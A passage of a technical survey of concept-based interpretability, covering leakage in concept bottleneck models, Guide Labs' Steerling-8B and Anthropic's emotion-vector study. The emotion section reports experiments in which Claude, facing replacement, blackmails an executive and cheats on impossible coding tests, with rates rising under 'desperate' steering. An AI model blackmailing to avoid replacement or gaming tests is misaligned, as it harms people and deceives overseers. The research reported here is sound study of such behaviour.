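|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
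| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. The same kind of ratio would give a hundred meaningless concepts a completeness of $(0.924-0.5)/(0.99-0.5) = 0.87$.

### Yes-or-no values and side channels

The most direct remedy for leakage is to pass only yes-or-no values, called hard concepts, to the second half of the network instead of soft scores. Havasi and colleagues compared the two on the bird data. Their measure of concept accuracy counts a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

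| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ almost never got every concept right but still identified 82% of the birds. Correcting the concepts of the joint models soon made their answers worse, because each correction overwrote information the model had encoded in its concept values. The hard models improved with correction.

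The last model predicts each concept using the concepts it has already predicted, so it can learn that fur rules out scales. This recovers most of the accuracy that the hard model lost. The two figures for this model are almost equal, as one would expect if the network in effect chooses a species and lists its attributes. That is easy when every photograph of a species has the same labels, but may be harder with other data.

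Hard concepts reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. A hundred random yes-or-no labels still correctly predicted whether a number was odd or even 78% of the time, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant hard concepts can leak information. Hard concepts also can't make up for a short list, because the model can no longer use information that the listed concepts leave out.

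Havasi and colleagues added a separate side channel for the missing information. It consists of unnamed yes-or-no units that the model uses alongside the named ones to predict the answer. They tested it with 100 unnamed units on the birds and 20 on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, which rises with abnormal vital signs, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". When they withheld some of the concepts, the hard model was less accurate than the soft joint model, but adding the side channel made it as accurate. Averaging out the side channel's contribution returned accuracy to that of the hard model without one, so the unnamed units had carried the information that the soft model leaked through its named concepts.

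The side channel also provides a measure of the coverage gap,

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)},$$

where $I(y;c)$ is the information that the true concepts $c$ give about the answer $y$, and the denominator is the information from the concepts and the input $x$ together. A value of 1 means that the input adds nothing to the concepts. Unlike the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, this ratio uses the true labels, so leaky scores don't raise it. It still depends on the labels matching their names.

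Researchers disagree about how much harm a side channel does. Koh and colleagues warned that it might duplicate a named concept, so that correcting the concept would no longer change the answer cleanly. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* treats the loss of interpretability and of the ability to correct concepts as a fact. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts side channels as another route for leakage. But Havasi and colleagues found that corrections worked as well with a side channel as without one on the hospital data, and almost as well on the bird data. Their result may differ from Mahinpei and colleagues' because they kept the named units hard, while Mahinpei and colleagues put a spare unit beside soft ones.

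Information that passes through the side channel has no name, so the explanation covers only part of the answer. Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck, involves the same compromise. The full model is also slower to train. Based on the times that Havasi and colleagues report, it took about 19 times as long as a soft model on the hospital data and five to six times as long on the bird data.

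### Measuring the leak

Recent papers measure leakage by asking how much more a predicted score reveals than the true label would. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty, $c$ is the hard concept and $\hat c$ the soft score. In the cat-and-dog example, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the answer and the soft scores remove it, so the leak is one bit.

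*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage without estimating information. It ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer and adds them one at a time, each time comparing the accuracy of predictions from the learned scores with that of predictions from the true labels. The leakage score averages the amounts by which the learned scores do better. Starting with the least relevant concepts makes leakage easier to see, because their true values should be of little use for predicting the answer.

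*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on two measures of leakage. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept gives about the answer, and interconcept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts give about each other.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
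| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These values come from a single training run. The concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector instead of one number, leaked more than the standard design. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that richer representations tend to amplify leakage, which is consistent with this result. A low leakage score is a good sign only if the network uses its concepts to predict the answer. ECBM scored lowest, but it predicts the answer from the image instead, so it has no working bottleneck and nothing needs to leak through its concepts.

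### Long lists and random words

Researchers can also lengthen a list that is too short. Human labels are expensive, so later researchers generated concepts with language models and scored them with models such as CLIP, much as in Language-Anchored Decomposition. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 generates about 26 concepts for each class of CIFAR-100, and about 17 remain after filtering.

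Longer lists of concepts raise accuracy, but the meaning of the concepts may contribute little to the gain. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) scored bird photographs by their CLIP similarity to each of 512 attributes written by GPT-3, then trained a linear classifier on the scores. The classifier did equally well when they replaced the attributes with 512 random phrases of one to five English words, and almost as well with 256 random phrases, but its accuracy fell sharply with 64.

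The explanation is linear algebra. Let $z$ be the embedding of a picture, with 512 numbers, and let the rows of a matrix $T$ be the embeddings of the phrases. The scores are $s = Tz$. A linear classifier working directly on the embedding would calculate $u^\top z$ for some weights $u$. If $T$ has 512 rows and none is a combination of the others, there are weights $a$ with $a^\top T = u^\top$, and therefore

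$$a^\top s = a^\top T z = u^\top z.$$

When the phrase scores cover all 512 dimensions of the embedding, a classifier on the scores can do anything a linear classifier on the embedding can do, regardless of what the phrases mean. Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work because their embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other, which also stops small errors in the scores from growing. With 64 phrases, the scores cover only 64 of the 512 dimensions, so the choice of phrases matters.

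Meaningful concepts help when the list is short. In long lists, phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did worse than random ones because their embeddings all point in similar directions, but in short lists they did better. Yan and colleagues therefore searched the attributes GPT-3 had generated for a small set that separates the species. With 32 attributes they reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for 32 drawn at random from the same pool.

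Other work has found that a description's content can matter little. CLIP classifies pictures better when each class name comes with descriptions written by a language model. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) drew descriptions at random and gave every class the same ones. Average accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 58.6% when each class had its own descriptions.

Lists from language models can also do worse than general ones. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a general, predefined list beat a generated one by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points on four image networks. The paper attributes this to false associations in the generated lists. This may be right, but the random-word result shows that a list can give higher accuracy without having more meaningful words.

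A better check is to run the same method with words that can't be relevant. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and random strings. At least one of the four vision-language models it examined gave high scores to both relevant and irrelevant concepts.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows that even a short explanation can fail this check. It tests VLG-CBM, a method in which an object detector labels the training pictures with concepts from a language model. When it replaced every bird concept with a random phrase such as "bird pizza", VLG-CBM could still identify species correctly using only one or two of these phrases. The detector looks for a concept only in pictures of classes that list it, so a phrase listed for one species can get positive labels only on that species and becomes another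 name for it. The leakage measures would not detect this, because they compare a concept's score with its label, and here the label already identifies the species.

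## Steerling-8B: a language model with supervised concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder

The start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in February 2026. The model applies a concept bottleneck to text. Before predicting a word, it expresses its activation as a sum of three parts: about 33,000 supervised concepts, whose names Guide Labs fixed in advance; about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels; and a residual. Only the supervised concepts belong to the knowledge set. The other two parts resemble the side channel that Havasi and colleagues added to their bottleneck models.

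The main accounts of the model are Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and a technical paper by the company's researchers, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

### Dividing a token's score

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most predict each token from the ones before it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts from a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it is most confident about. For each blank, a transformer computes an activation $h$ of 4,096 numbers, and a concept module rewrites it as

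$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Each supervised concept has a concept vector $K_i$ and a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Each discovered concept likewise has a vector $U_j$ and a score $u_j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual.

The output layer gives each token $y$ in the vocabulary a number called a logit, which is the inner product of $h$ with a vector $W_y$. This operation is linear, so the logit is also a sum:

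$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Suppose the concept "contract law" has a score of 0.9, and its vector has an inner product of 3 with the token "plaintiff". The concept then contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to that token's logit. If "formal tone" contributes 0.3, the discovered concepts 1.2 and the residual 0.8, the logit is 5. Setting only "contract law" to zero would lower it by exactly 2.7. With a non-linear output layer, the effect of removing one concept would depend on the others, so there would be no single correct way to divide the total. In the finished model, at most 160 concepts contribute to a token, because the module keeps only the 32 highest-scoring supervised concepts and the 128 highest-scoring discovered ones.

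The division is exact for logits but not for probabilities, which depend on how a token's logit compares with all the others. A concept that raised every logit by 2 would add 2 to the logit for "plaintiff" without making the word any more likely. The division also covers only the last step, and doesn't explain how the transformer computed $h$. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

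The residual makes the sum equal $h$ by definition, so random vectors with random scores would divide the logit just as exactly. Exactness is therefore no evidence that the concepts are the right ones. An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, so only the two concept sums reached the output layer. Madsen and colleagues tried omitting the residual again in a smaller model, but they kept it because the model performed much worse without it.

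Other divisions are also possible. The module has about 135,000 concept vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the way it stores the discovered concepts confines their vectors to a 256-dimensional subspace. With so many more vectors than dimensions, different combinations of concepts can add up to the same activation, as dark red and salmon did. The module's training determines which combination it outputs. This ambiguity remains even though each concept has its own vector, which Madsen and colleagues give as the reason the module avoids superposition.

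### How Guide Labs made the concept library

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough to cover a language model's training text, so it built one with an automated process called Atlas. Madsen and colleagues describe three stages.

The first stage produced about 14 million different tags. Guide Labs sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million passages, most of them about 150 tokens long. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model from 2025, tagged each passage using a template. For web text, the template covers the topic, purpose, tone and any secondary subjects. For example, a passage about finding rare Pokémon received tags such as "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide".

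In the second stage, an algorithm grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity, so "missing pet" and "missing dog" could end up in the same cluster. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't fit together, and Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs then added roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for topics related to AI alignment, which brought the total to 33,732.

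The third stage trains a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million labelled passages. The annotator then labels the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

Science accounts for 38% of the library, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Analysis, geometry and algebra alone account for more than 3,700 concepts. Madsen and colleagues say that these proportions reflect the training corpus rather than an editorial choice, but they balanced the sample across web text, academic writing, mathematics, code and question-and-answer exchanges. In the main training corpus, more than four-fifths of the tokens are web text or rephrasings of it, and only about 2% come from the dedicated mathematics collections. The library therefore probably divides mathematics into finer topics than it would if the sample had matched the corpus's proportions.

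The template also limits what the library can contain. It covers what a passage is about and, in general terms, how it is written, so the library probably has few names for grammar, spelling and word choice. Only eight labels are designed for checking the model for unsafe behaviour, although some of the ordinary topics may also help.

The labels become less accurate at each stage. Mistral rated how well labels fitted their passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50 and the annotator's predictions 2.94. Mistral had written the tags and concept names itself, but people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave slightly higher scores.

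These ratings measure whether the assigned labels fit, not whether any labels are missing. Ismail and colleagues say that an unlabelled concept counts as unknown rather than absent, but the loss formula in both papers treats it as absent. Training therefore teaches Steerling-8B to miss concepts that the annotator tends to miss. Incomplete database entries cause the same problem when they are used as labels.

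Guide Labs also tested whether the concepts make sense to people. Nine people saw lists of words that occur unusually often in passages with a given concept, but not the concept's name. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 concepts, people then rated how well several names fitted the words. In this small sample, the names Mistral wrote for Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts.

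### What the company's figures include

Guide Labs reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the token-level contribution on held-out text. Let $s$, $d$ and $r$ be the parts of a token's logit that come from the supervised concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual. The technical paper defines the module's contribution as

$$\frac{|s|+|d|}{|s|+|d|+|r|},$$

averaged over many predictions. It gives values of 0.876 after the second phase of training and 0.893 for the version that follows instructions.

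Only $s$ comes from prior knowledge, and the combined figure doesn't show how large it is. The figure is 84% for a token with $s=7.4$, $d=1$ and $r=1.6$, and also for one with $s=1$, $d=7.4$ and $r=1.6$. The discovered share could well be large, because training fits the discovered concepts to whatever part of $h$ the labelled concepts leave over. Most labels concern topics, while predicting a word also requires grammar and the immediate wording.

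The absolute values can also hide cancellation. With $s=5$, $d=-5$ and $r=1$, the formula gives 91%, although the first two contributions cancel and the logit equals the residual's contribution. A training penalty on correlation between the supervised and discovered parts makes systematic cancellation less likely, but the measure of that correlation rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues interpret this rise as more overlap between the two parts. If both parts carry the same information, the division of credit between them is partly arbitrary.

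Removing the residual is a better test because it changes what the output layer receives. Guide Labs reports that removing it only slightly affected results on several standard benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the decision to keep the residual for performance, since that decision was based on smaller models trained without one, and a few benchmarks may not need everything the residual carries. The test also left the discovered concepts in place, so it doesn't show how well the model would do with the supervised concepts alone.

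Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting supervised concepts. The labels used to score detection presumably come from Atlas, in which case the figure measures agreement with Atlas rather than with people.

Even with a high AUC, false alarms can outnumber correct detections of rare concepts, as they did for the unit named "sky". The annotator assigned about eight labels per passage in its own test, so the average concept would occur in roughly one passage in 4,000. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the passages that have a concept and 10% of those that lack it, which is about as good as is possible with such an AUC. In 40,000 passages, it would flag 9 of the 10 that have the concept and about 4,000 that lack it.

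The technical paper measures detection by the average cross-entropy per concept, which is 0.002. A low value is easy to reach because nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage. With eight labels among 33,732 concepts, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0022. The AUC is therefore more informative than the cross-entropy.

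### Names from the vocabulary

The discovered concepts have no names at first. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them by projecting each concept vector $U_j$ onto the vocabulary. This means calculating $U_j^\top W_y$ for each of the roughly 100,000 tokens $y$ and reading the tokens with the highest values. If these were "SELECT", "WHERE" and "JOIN", the concept could be called "SQL query keywords".

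The company's examples include concepts for British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors and garbled characters. These all concern the form of a text rather than its topic, so the model seems to have learned some of what the tagging template left out. The company chose the examples, so they may be clearer than most.

Guide Labs compared the two groups of concepts on a coherence score computed from the model's vectors. Supervised concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model that saw each concept's top tokens and label rated both groups about 7 to 8 out of 10 for crispness. This rating shows that the tokens share a theme, but not that the concept is active when the theme appears in a text.

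Projection shows which tokens a concept makes more likely, which can differ from what activates the concept. For example, a concept might become active after a question and promote "yes" and "no". Someone who saw only its top tokens might name it "agreement", because the connection with questions is visible only in the passages where the concept is active. Network Dissection has the opposite limitation, since it names a unit by the images that activate it and ignores the unit's effect on the output.

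Single tokens also suit some concepts better than others. Contract law has its own vocabulary, but sarcasm and step-by-step reasoning can use almost any words. A language model rated how well the top tokens matched the known names of the supervised concepts. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means many tokens are off-topic and 4 means the match has only minor noise. Names inferred from tokens alone are therefore likely to be inaccurate for some of the discovered concepts.

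A list of top tokens also leaves out the tokens whose logits a concept vector lowers, and the concept's name doesn't describe them either. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing", the model became more likely to produce "problem" and "breakpoints". These words have nothing to do with publishing, but their inner products with the vector were negative, so subtracting it raised their logits.

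To show how unusual readable concepts are, Guide Labs projected random neuron directions from three other language models onto each model's vocabulary and found no clear themes. This comparison is weak because single neurons often mix several meanings. Sparse autoencoder features from the same models would have been a fairer test.

### Training on the labels

A forum post with the same title as the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs trains the concept scores to match labels, so the model may learn to produce plausible scores that have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the output of the tool meant to inspect it. Such training can change the tool's output without changing how the model otherwise works.

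The residual makes this objection stronger. If the module gave "contract law" a score of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the residual would absorb the difference, so $h$ and every logit would stay the same. In ordinary use, the concept scores therefore describe the activation without determining it. They affect the output only if someone removes the residual or edits a score while holding the residual fixed. Training partly counteracts this by randomly setting part of the residual to zero, so the model can't rely on it completely. The benchmark results without the residual also suggest the supervised and discovered concepts together contain most of the information those tasks need.

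Guide Labs defends its design by arguing that a probe can find information the model never uses. Its *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that reliable control requires a model designed for it. The concept vectors in Steerling-8B are part of the sum that the output layer receives, but their names could still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is possible, for example if the score for "sports" also carried information about gender. To limit leakage, they replaced the model's own concept scores with the labels during training, always at first and later half the time. They had stopped by the end of the second phase of training, because no labels are available when the model is in use. None of their four measures of interpretability tests for leakage.

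Steering provides some evidence about what the vectors do. Madsen and colleagues steered the model towards each of 72 randomly chosen concepts while it wrote a continuation, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering after the first phase of training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
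| Steering after the second phase | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The first two rows also come from the model after the first phase. Steering produced more of the concept than a prompt did, but the text was worse. For about a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones, adding the vector never raised the concept's score at any steering strength. The module uses separate weights to detect a concept and to represent it, and the two sets of weights evidently didn't match for these concepts.

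In the second phase, Guide Labs trained the model to score a concept highly whenever its vector had been added, and to produce words typical of that concept. The improvement therefore shows that a model can learn to respond to steering, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the concept the same way without steering.

The effect of suppressing a concept is also hard to interpret. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) identifies the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppresses them. The suppression method in the technical paper subtracts the concept's vector from the activations and lowers the logits of the tokens the concept promotes, whether or not the concept was active. Lowering the logits could by itself remove harmful words, even if the concept hadn't caused them.

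All these results come from Guide Labs. An independent test could remove the supervised part of the sum, leave the discovered part and the residual unchanged, and compare the damage with that from removing a random vector of the same length. Outsiders could run this test because the weights are public, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a local machine.

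## Emotion vectors: reading a language model through 171 emotion words

Guide Labs built a vocabulary into Steerling-8B during training, but researchers can also apply one to a model that is already trained, as Kim and colleagues did with image networks. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues applied 171 English emotion words to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to know whether the model represents emotions such as desperation and calm, and whether these representations affect its behaviour. They call such effects "functional emotions" and stress that the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

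### From a word to a vector

The list runs alphabetically from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. The topics are everyday events, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence or someone finding their grandmother's ring in a pawn shop. Claude's instructions were never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym in the story, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and physical sensations.

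The stories for every emotion cover the same topics, so differences in topic can't end up in the vectors. The writer's habits are harder to balance. In the five example stories the paper prints for "nervous", two characters wipe their sweaty palms on their jeans. So does one character in the examples for "desperate" and one in those for "guilty". If stock gestures like this are common in the full set, they make the three vectors more alike.

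Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories through the model and recorded the activations, mostly using a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They averaged over all tokens from the 50th onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. If $m_e$ is the average activation over the stories for emotion $e$, and $n=171$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = m_e - \bar m, \qquad \bar m = \frac1n\sum_j m_j.$$

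This is a difference of means in which the whole list is the comparison group. The last step removes variation unrelated to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that account for half their variance, and removed each vector's component along those directions. They report that their main findings also hold without this step.

### The other words set the zero point

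Because the method subtracts the mean over all emotions, every vector depends on every word in the list. Adding a word $w$ moves the mean towards the stories for $w$, so each existing vector becomes

$$v_e' = v_e - \frac{m_w-\bar m}{n+1}.$$

Suppose that, along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, the stories for "happy", "calm" and "sad" average 3, 1 and −4. Subtracting their mean of 0 leaves "calm" with a component of 1, which is slightly pleasant. Adding "ecstatic" at 8 raises the mean to 2, so the component of "calm" falls to −1, which is slightly unpleasant, even though its stories and the model haven't changed.

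Adding a 172nd word moves the mean by only 1/172 of the distance between the mean and the new word's vector. Adding or dropping a whole group has a larger effect, and the groups in this list differ greatly in size. Sofroniew and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the vectors into ten clusters, which Claude then named.

| Cluster | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, scared, surprised, puzzled |
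| Despair and Shame | 32 | desperate, guilty, lonely, nostalgic |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | angry, furious, stubborn |
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, ecstatic, eager |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, thankful, hopeful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, docile |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, serene, safe |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, smug, vengeful |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
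| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |

Dropping $k$ words whose average vector is $\bar g$ adds $\frac{k}{n-k}\,\bar g$ to every remaining vector. Dropping the largest cluster, fear and overwhelm, would add $41/130 = 0.32$ times its average vector to all the others, including "happy". The difference between any two remaining vectors would stay the same, since both shift equally, but their scores and the angle between them would change.

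Subtracting the mean also makes the 171 vectors sum to zero, so no activation can score positively on all of them. It removes whatever the stories have in common, including the fact that each is about a character with a strong feeling. An emotional passage that was equally close to all 171 words would score near zero on every vector.

### What raises the scores

Sofroniew and colleagues checked the vectors on unrelated text by scoring a large collection of documents and chat logs. The highest-scoring passages for each vector illustrated that vector's emotion. They also scored 12 prompts that describe a situation, such as a dog's death or a break-in, without naming the feeling, and the matching vectors scored high. All 12 prompts also raised the score for "loving", which the researchers think reflects the model's tendency to reply with empathy.

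*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions how much such results show. It repeated the story procedure with static word vectors, which are the same in every context, as in word2vec. Averaging the vectors of a story's words was enough to identify its emotion, even when the topic was new and the emotion word was banned. The emotion words' own vectors achieved most of this performance, with AUCs 0.04 to 0.13 below those of directions learned from stories. A story about desperation can avoid the word and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a departed wife, which tend to occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. Anthropic hasn't released its full set of stories, so this tests the procedure rather than Claude's activations.

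A second check by Sofroniew and colleagues is harder to explain by word associations. They varied only the number of milligrams in a sentence about having taken Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell. In a similar pair of prompts, with 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, the early layers showed no clear difference in the "terrified" score at the number itself. The difference appeared in later layers, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the sentence.

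The layout of the vectors resembles the one psychologists have found in human ratings. The 171 vectors vary most along a direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, a dimension called valence, which accounts for 26% of their variance. The второй direction accounts for 15% and roughly tracks arousal, or intensity. For the 45 words that have human ratings, the first direction correlates with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the resemblance surprising, since a simple model of word meanings might give a similar layout, and they treat it as a sanity check.

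The scores reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words rather than a lasting mood. That emotion can belong to the user, the assistant or a fictional character. Scores at the last token before the assistant's reply correlated at 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe to distinguish 15 emotions in dialogues where speakers hid their feelings or discussed something else. On held-out dialogues, where chance accuracy is 7%, the probe was right 71 to 83% of the time in four of the five kinds of scenario and 39% in the fifth. But they suspect that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues, because the ordinary documents that scored highest on the probe had little discernible emotional content.

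### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

To test whether the emotion vectors are linked to preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64 and asked it to choose one from each pair. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, which rank chess players by whom they beat. They also scored each activity's description on the emotion vectors. Scores for "blissful" correlated with the activities' ratings at 0.71, and scores for "hostile" at −0.74.

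Steering moved the ratings in the expected direction. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with the original link between score and preference. How pleasant a word is accounts for much of this pattern, so far fewer than 171 separate emotions may be enough to explain it.

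The added vectors were also half as long as a typical activation (a strength of 0.5), which is enough to disrupt how the model interprets the activity. When Claude was steered with "blissful" at this strength and asked to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. At a strength of 0.3, it still mentioned the fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming". Part of the change in preferences may therefore come from the model misinterpreting the activities.

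The experiments on misconduct used much weaker steering. In the first, which tests for blackmail, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another system will replace it within minutes, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that this experiment used an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the released model rarely resorts to blackmail. In the second, Claude must write code for tests it can't pass without cheating. One task requires adding up 100,000 numbers about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The tests use evenly spaced numbers, so Claude can cheat by checking the first few and applying a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists.

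| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, Claude's rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector subtracted at a strength of 0.1 to about 70% with it added at the same strength. In one example where Claude cheated with the vector added, its written reasoning showed no sign of agitation, so someone reading only the text would have missed the vector's influence.

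Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so neither the act of adding a vector nor unpleasantness alone explains the increase with "desperate". A lower blackmail rate doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour, though. Strongly subtracting "calm" often led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company, which is about as bad but doesn't count as blackmail.

"Desperate" may also be the wrong name for the vector. The tokens it promotes include "urgent" and "bankrupt", and it scores high when Claude urges a user to call a helpline. The blackmail scenario has a deadline seven minutes away. The vector may partly represent urgency, which can occur without despair, but "urgent" isn't one of the 171 emotion words. Stories about calm people doing urgent work, such as surgeons, could help separate urgency from despair.

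### Two informal replications

Two informal projects have repeated parts of the study on models with public weights. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and had an AI coding agent write the code. *Gemotions* used Gemma4-31B, a newer model from Google, compressed to fit on one graphics card.

The detection results carried over to Llama. For 9 of 12 prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, the matching vector scored highest of the 12 tested. When Hong varied a number in a sentence, such as the dose of Tylenol, the scores moved in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases. Scores also predicted preferences, with a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction for 139 of the 171 words. Many of these words are near-synonyms, so the 139 correlations aren't independent. Hong's list also includes "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted",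 which Anthropic's doesn't, and because the mean is subtracted from every vector, any difference between the lists affects all of them.

Steering Llama gave the opposite result. Vectors associated with preferred activities lowered the ratings of the activities they were added to, with a correlation of −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Hong attributes this to pleasant emotions making Llama reject unsafe activities more firmly, which pulled down the average. But the effects were tiny, from about −5 to +1 rating points, compared with −300 to +200 in Claude. The choice of layer may also be responsible, since Hong steered at layer 21 of 32, and steering Claude strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers.

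In Gemma, valence was again the main dimension, accounting for 32 to 39% of the variance at all 11 layers tested. The second dimension ran from words like "stubborn" and "vindictive" to words like "serene" and "nostalgic", and did not correspond to arousal. Without steering, the model blackmailed in 86% of trials, which left little room for an increase. The rate rose to 89% with "desperate" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted, and fell to 82% with "calm" added. *Gemotions* treats these changes as evidence of causal influence. However, with 100 trials per condition, even the difference between 82% and 91% could be due to chance (p-value of about 0.06).

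*Gemotions* also scored 5,000 samples from each of two collections, one of mixed documents and one of chatbot conversations. In both, "reflective", "lonely" and "desperate" had the highest average scores, in that order. The project presents this agreement as validation, but such different texts are unlikely to be mostly about loneliness and despair. More likely, Gemma's average activation has a fixed projection onto each vector, which raises some scores regardless of the text. Subtracting the average activation $\mu$ before scoring would remove this effect.

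### What an everyday vocabulary misses

In the method section of the Claude study, Sofroniew and colleagues call the 171 words "diverse" but give no rule for choosing them. Some common words are absent, including "curious", "confused", "disappointed" and "interested". When the researchers asked Claude without steering how it felt, its answer began "I feel engaged and attentive right now". Neither adjective is on the list. This answer is weak evidence about the model's activations, but it shows that a list of human emotions may lack words the model uses to describe itself.

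Elsewhere the list has many words for nearly the same thing. In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.974, and those for "obstinate" and "stubborn" 0.967. A frightening passage will tend to put "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" near the top together, so their appearance is closer to one finding than three. At the layer *Gemotions* used for most of its analysis, five directions account for 70% of the variance among all 171 vectors.

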